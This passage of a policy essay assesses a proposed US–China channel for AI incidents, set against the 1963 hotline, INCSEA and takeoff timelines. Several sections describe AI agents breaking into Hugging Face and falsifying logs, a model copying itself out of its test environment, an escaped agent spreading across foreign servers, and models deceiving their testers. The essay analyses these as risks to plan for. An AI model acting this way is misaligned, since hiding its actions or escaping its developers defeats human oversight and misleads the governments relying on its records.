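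In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, estimated how much AI could progress through better software alone. They assumed that AI systems could already do all the research and that computing power stayed fixed. They put the chance of more than three years' progress in under a year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of more than ten years' progress at about 20 per cent. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also of Forethought, suggested in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could drive a century of technological progress within a few years. Their estimate covers technology in general, much of which needs laboratories and factories as well as software.

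Some researchers expect no takeoff. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would change society over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. If they are right, governments have plenty of time to reach such agreements.

### The hotline's timetable

The table compares the hotline's dates, counted from the end of the missile crisis, with takeoffs lasting four months (120 days), one year and three years. It assumes the shock comes on the first day of the takeoff.

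| Stage | Day it finished in 1962–63 | Four-month takeoff | One-year takeoff | Three-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | 45 | Finished | Finished | Finished |
| Soviet acceptance | 159 | Unfinished | Finished | Finished |
| Signature | 235 | Unfinished | Finished | Finished |
| Link opens | 306 | Unfinished | Finished, 59 days left | Finished, 789 days left |

On the hotline's timeline, a four-month takeoff would end while Washington was still waiting for an answer. In a one-year takeoff, the link would operate only for the last two months, which may well be the most dangerous. Three years would be enough time to set up a hotline, but not every similar agreement. INCSEA took 1,500 days from proposal to signature, and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers took 1,521 days from the Senate resolution to the start of formal operations, both just over four years.

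Counting from the first day of a takeoff also gives a generous estimate of the time governments would have to negotiate. Everyone knew the missile crisis was happening, but a takeoff would begin inside a company, and the first event to frighten both governments might come halfway through or near the end.

However, the two governments have already completed some of these stages. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, May 2026) reported that Xi had seemed convinced of the need for an emergency AI channel at his 2023 summit with Biden. A specific offer came nearly three years later. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. The White House announced a channel five days later. As with the hotline,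 most of the time was spent waiting for governments to decide.

That announcement looks more like the Soviet acceptance in principle of 5 April 1963 than the signing of the hotline agreement that June. The text signed in June 1963 listed the equipment and divided the costs, and nothing like it was public in 2026. Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, reported on 3 October, a week after the announcement, that Washington was still going to propose an emergency notification system. The 70 days from the announcement to 4 December 2026 are therefore not equivalent to the hotline's wait from signature to operation, though the two periods are almost exactly the same length. If the AI channel kept to the hotline's pace from acceptance in principle, the two governments would sign a text on 10 December 2026 and open the channel on 19 February 2027.

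That remaining work took 147 days in 1963, slightly too long for a four-month takeoff. The last stage, arranging equipment and staff, would fit. If the US and China had already signed a text, they could therefore finish in time even in the shortest case.

A fast takeoff could also make an agreement outdated before it took effect. The telegraph line agreed in June 1963 was still suitable when it opened 71 days later. If AI research were running at ten times its usual pace, the same delay would bring almost two years' worth of ordinary progress, and a list of dangerous systems drawn up at the signing could omit important new ones by the time the channel opened. It would be safer to define an incident by its effects, such as an AI system entering a foreign network without permission, because that definition would still cover newer models.

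AI could also save some time. Translating Khrushchev's letter took two hours in October 1962 and would take seconds now, and drafting would be faster. But most of the Cold War delays came from ministries and leaders taking time to decide, and it is unclear whether a takeoff would speed up their decisions or stall them.

### The case that one could form

The US and Chinese governments both say they fear AI accidents, and each has its own reasons to be sincere. R. Edelman said in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that "mutual anxiety" about AI and national security seemed to unite the two countries, which was only a slight overstatement. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, and Xi has singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern.

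When the US and China held their first AI talks in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, attendees told the Los Angeles Times. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, explains that the Americans had brought technical experts, while the Chinese had brought foreign policy specialists who wanted the controls lifted. Since then, he writes, Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results resembled what his company had found. If both countries find similar dangers with their own tests, neither has to rely on the other's claims about those dangers.

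A channel also requires very little of either government, since neither has to limit its AI developers, admit inspectors or settle an argument about chips. Stanciuc reports that Bessent kept export controls out of the September proposal, which removed the subject that had spoiled the talks in Geneva. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the channel is a separate provision from the AI dialogue, so in principle it could continue if the dialogue lapsed.

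Officials can also write most of the text now. They could agree on the form of a notice before they agree on when to send one, as American and Soviet specialists did with dozens of message formats in 1988. A first notice about an AI incident might need to contain only:

- when the incident began and which networks or services it has affected
- whether a government or company ordered it
- which of these statements investigators have confirmed and which are guesses
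- how the other country can recognise and block the activity
- whom to contact, and when the next message will come.

None of this depends on how capable the AI systems are, so a form written in 2026 should still work during a takeoff.

### Proposals for an AI agreement

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre made one of the earlier proposals in *AI and International Stability*, which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published in 2021. They suggested an international autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on INCSEA, for military ships, aircraft and vehicles that operate without a crew. It would set rules for how these machines behave when they meet another country's forces, so that commanders could better predict what the machines would do.

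INCSEA's rules suit autonomous ships well in one respect, since engineers can write them into a ship's software, whereas a captain may forget or ignore them. The other navy can also see from outside whether the ship keeps its distance. But INCSEA relied on captains to recognise unusual situations and to explain themselves afterwards. An autonomous ship might follow every rule and still do something dangerous that its designers had not thought of. The proposal deals with machines at sea, on land and in the air, so it would not cover an AI agent that escapes from a company's test, which is the sort of incident Washington and Beijing were discussing in 2026.

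Two proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, come closer to that. The first, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommends a standing body that would meet regularly to agree on definitions, share information routinely, write notification procedures and review incidents. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups that included technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry.

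Godek and Elmgren model their proposal on the 1998 US–China maritime agreement because it shows that the two governments can keep up narrow, regular talks. The choice is odd, since that agreement had achieved little after sixteen years and provided no way to make an urgent call. Their version would add the notification procedures it lacked, but would probably still be too slow if the members had to agree on definitions before anyone could send a warning. The yearly review is the better part to copy. In INCSEA's reviews, naval officers talked frankly about their own side's conduct, and both navies changed some of their practices.

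Elmgren and Koh wrote the second proposal after the Beijing summit of May 2026, when no AI channel existed. It is more specific than anything the two governments have published. They call for a voluntary bilateral channel limited to technical facts. Officials would also use it for routine messages to keep it in working order. The governments would use it to report malfunctions, loss of control, theft of models by criminals and misuse by non-state groups. Accusations that the other government was behind an attack would go elsewhere.

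That last rule would avoid the problem with the American warning to Russia in 2016, in which the sender was accusing the recipient, but it may be hard to follow. A government that discovers an attack will often not know whether it was accidental, criminal or ordered by a state. It would naturally use the channel to ask, and Beijing could take even a neutral question as an accusation.

They define an AI incident as an event in which a system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". The definition is based on effects, so it would not go out of date during a takeoff. But it leaves out problems that develop slowly, and its threshold is high. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 might not have met it. A model that had begun deceiving its developers but had not yet damaged anything almost certainly would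 not, even though such deception is an early sign of loss of control.

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department, which already runs the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, run the American office with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is the government body that tests new models under agreements with the leading companies. An "AI Risk Reduction Center" could have a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI, much as the nuclear center pairs a diplomat with an air force officer. In Beijing, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI models. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian offices because China has often cut off military contacts in protest.

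They also argue that existing lines are too slow, citing a requirement to give 48 hours' notice before a call on the Defense Telephone Link. This is slightly unfair, because the 2015 procedure lets a ministry skip the notice in a crisis. But American officials did struggle to reach China in March 2009, when Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. Kristen Gunness, then an adviser at the Pentagon, told Fortune (2023), "No one answered. It just rang." Officials spoke about 24 hours later.

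Chinese proposals are less detailed, at least in public. The Chinese scholar whose views appeared in the aisafetychina newsletter in June 2026 wanted communication mechanisms for AI incidents but did not say who would run them. Gong Ke suggested requiring China's own companies to report incidents. This domestic rule would also help any US–China channel, because Beijing needs to know about an accident before it can tell Washington.

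Singer instead proposes that the two governments start by comparing how they test models for extreme risks, including how they organise "red teams", groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. This would do nothing by itself in an emergency, but it might help officials understand an emergency message, since they would at least agree on what a failed test meant.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he says. Each government could rehearse such scenarios alone, without any negotiation. The two could then practise a few together, which would quickly show whether each side answers when the other calls.

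### Who would know, and what they would reveal

In 1963, governments held the information worth sending over the hotline. AI incidents will usually come to light first in a company, as the July break-in did, and OpenAI needed about a week to connect that attack with its own test. Such delays could grow during a takeoff, because AI systems would be doing much of the research and the few employees who understood an incident might be under orders to keep it secret.

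The remedy is to require companies to report serious incidents to their own government, which each country can do without a foreign agreement. Paul Triolo, the technology consultant, thinks this requirement must come before any international threshold. Elmgren and Koh admit that both countries' reporting systems are underdeveloped but say that waiting for them to mature may take too long. They are probably right about the timing. Governments can use a channel to ask questions even when they have little information to share, and having one may push officials to find out what their companies know. But if one side's answers were regularly wrong or late, the other would soon stop trusting the channel, so the reporting requirement should follow quickly.

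A company and its government may have another reason to stay silent. Reporting that an AI agent got through a certain defence reveals to the other country that such an agent exists. The 1971 duty to report radar alarms had the same drawback, but the secret may be worth more with AI, because a rival that learns that something is possible can direct its researchers towards it.

Singer proposes setting limits beforehand on what the countries share. Neither should share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology or explain how it gets a model to disclose sensitive information. He also wants the US government to consult the leading AI companies so that officials don't give away secrets by mistake, while remembering that the companies have their own interests. A notice like the one sketched above would contain only what the other country needs to defend itself. If the incident has already reached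 that country's networks, its investigators will have their own records of what the agent did, so there is less to keep secret.

This reply is much weaker when nothing has left the company. Suppose a model copies itself out of its test environment and the developer catches it an hour later. Beijing would very much like to know, but Washington would gain almost nothing by telling it, so a voluntary channel will probably miss such cases. The Accidents Measures Agreement had a similar gap, since it let a government keep quiet about an accident it judged unlikely to start a war. The gap could matter more for AI, because an escape at one company may reveal a fault that other companies' models share, while a warhead burning in its silo doesn't make another more likely to burn.

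### Speed and forgery

The July break-in lasted about three days, but a faster one could end before anyone had drafted a message. The fastest of the timed hotline messages of June 1967 took 10 minutes to reach President Johnson, and an AI agent can do a great deal in that time.

The hotline, however, was meant to influence what the other government did after an accident, not to prevent the accident. People will still take hours or days to decide on retaliation, provided that they are the ones deciding. The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 could matter here. Bessent told CNBC, in remarks carried by AsiaOne, that competition in AI would not affect it. Even a slow channel has a chance if commanders keep that decision for themselves, but no message written by a person will arrive in time if they let machines choose a response within seconds.

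Officials can save more time by deciding in advance what a duty officer may send without permission, as the nuclear centers do. Gottemoeller and Zhukov say such a channel needs someone to quickly pick up the message, process it and pass it to the right agencies. Elmgren and Koh hope the Cyberspace Administration could get a notice to Chinese technical experts without first sending it to political superiors. That may be optimistic, given how reluctant Chinese officials have been to talk to Americans without instructions. It would be more realistic to ask for an automatic acknowledgement and permission to act on technical warnings than for permission to reply.

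AI also makes forgery easy. A program can imitate a leader's voice well enough to fool a listener, and someone could broadcast a false announcement of war. This strengthens the argument for a text link with good encryption, because officials will need one source they can check. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, one of the main benefits of the nuclear centers is that each can be confident about where a message came from.

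Secrecy alone would not provide that confidence. The one-time tape of 1963 hid a message perfectly but did not show whether anyone had altered it. In the earlier example, the letter A was sent as 1 0 1 0 1. Someone who knew that the first letter was A could change the second digit, and the receiving machine would print E. Modern systems detect such changes with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If anyone changes a character, the signature no longer matches the message.

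A signature proves who sent a message, but the sender can still be mistaken. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. If OpenAI's staff had believed those logs, an honest official could have sent Beijing a signed notice that was false. As AI systems become better at deception, this may be a bigger danger than forged messages. Investigators can reduce it by checking records that the AI system could not access. Separating confirmed facts from guesses in the notice would at least keep a mistake from looking like a lie later.

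### Whether the two governments would feel the same urgency

The Cuban missile crisis made both governments fear nuclear war at the same time. An AI accident might hurt only one country, and the other might care more about exploiting the accident than about preventing another.

At least one AI scare has alarmed both governments. In May 2026 American officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model capable of breaking into a wide range of computer systems, had prompted quiet talks about reviving an emergency channel. Elmgren and Koh think that roughly equal fears are also the best protection against Chinese demands for concessions, because a government that wants the channel can't easily demand something in return for agreeing to it.

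But the two governments may fear the same model for different reasons. Washington could worry that criminals would get hold of Mythos or that it would behave unpredictably, and a channel for accidents would be useful to both countries in those cases. Beijing could reasonably see Mythos as an American cyberweapon, and China's natural response to that is to catch up. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe a trip made to China shortly before the May summit to argue that loss of control was a danger to both countries. That argument does not depend on who owns the model, so it may be a better basis for the channel than alarm at one company's product. A shared fright isn't essential anyway, since the Accidents Measures Agreement followed no particular crisis.

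The last difference from 1963, and perhaps the hardest to overcome, is that the leading country in a takeoff could pull further ahead every month and might want to put off anything that invited questions. In 1963, neither superpower expected to win the Cold War by waiting a few months to sign the hotline memorandum. President Trump said on 20 November that the United States was ahead of China and that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent said the same day that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

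Both men still favoured working with China on safety. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its advantage. A channel allows this because using it does not slow anyone's research. The United States also has its own reason to want one. Its models are the most capable, so it may well have the first serious accident, and it will then need Beijing to believe that the accident was not an attack. Trust takes time to build, so it would be foolish to wait for an accident before starting.

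The country that is behind, in turn, suspects the one that is ahead. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". In 2026, the US can reasonably reply that a communication channel doesn't limit any capability. That reply would be less convincing if China came to believe that a few months of American progress could leave it permanently behind. Beijing might then see talks about accidents as a way of keeping it quiet, and might decide it would do better to demand a halt.

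A new channel started from scratch would almost certainly not be ready in time if the takeoff lasted only a few months. The one agreed in September 2026 could be ready if the two governments finished the text and named the offices beforehand. A takeoff of several years would leave enough time, but the leading side would also be tempted to delay for longer.

### What messages could do about loss of control

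The hotline worked by influencing people. Launching a nuclear weapon takes a human order, so a message that changes a leader's mind can prevent a war. In a loss of control, the danger comes from an AI system that is not a party to any agreement, and messages between governments would not stop it. A channel would still be valuable because it can prevent the war that might follow if one government mistook the system's actions for an attack by the other.

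Messages could help more directly in one situation. Suppose an American company's agent escapes and copies itself onto rented computers in several countries, including China. The company can switch off its own machines but has no authority over those in China.

1. The American center sends Beijing the addresses of the computers involved and a way to recognise the agent's programs.
2. Chinese officials order the companies that own those computers to disconnect them, and keep copies of the logs as evidence.
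3. They tell Washington what they found, including any copies that the Americans had missed.
4. Both governments keep searching, because one surviving copy may be enough to start again.

Neither country could carry out this search alone, so communication would add something that better safety work at home could not. The search requires that there be few enough copies to find, that the agent spread more slowly than two bureaucracies can act, and that Washington be willing to hand over details of an American model. These conditions may not hold. An agent much more capable than its pursuers would probably defeat the search altogether. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. If he is right, the channel is useful for early escapes, when the system can still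 make mistakes.

Messages might also help before anything escapes. If one country's researchers find that a common training method produces models that deceive their testers, a warning could lead developers in the other country to change their methods. This is the best argument for adding Singer's exchanges on testing to an incident channel. But the warning would work only if companies were willing to lose time, or give up a promising method, because of a message from a rival. A company that believes its competitor is a month behind may ignore it.

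The information could even make things worse. Beijing would learn from news of an American accident how far American systems had advanced, and might respond by spending more on its own. China has made a similar complaint about safety rules, which it says encourage American pilots to fly closer. There is no evidence yet on which effect would be stronger, because the channel has not carried a message.

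Communication alone would therefore do little about the main cause of loss of control, which is that developers may build systems they can't control because they fear falling behind. Reducing that pressure would take limits that both countries accepted, and probably a way for each to check what happens inside the other's data centres. Neither government is asking for this. Trump has said that he opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, and Gong Ke and other Chinese experts have argued against slowing it down. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI development, but that is a minority position in Congress.

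An incident channel could still affect that argument over the next few years. If it carried regular, honest reports, leaders in both countries would learn how often AI systems escape their developers' control and how serious the escapes are. They now learn this mostly from companies that have an interest in the answer. Repeated reports of serious incidents from both countries would be better evidence for limits than a warning from either one, and repeated reports of harmless incidents would be evidence against limits.
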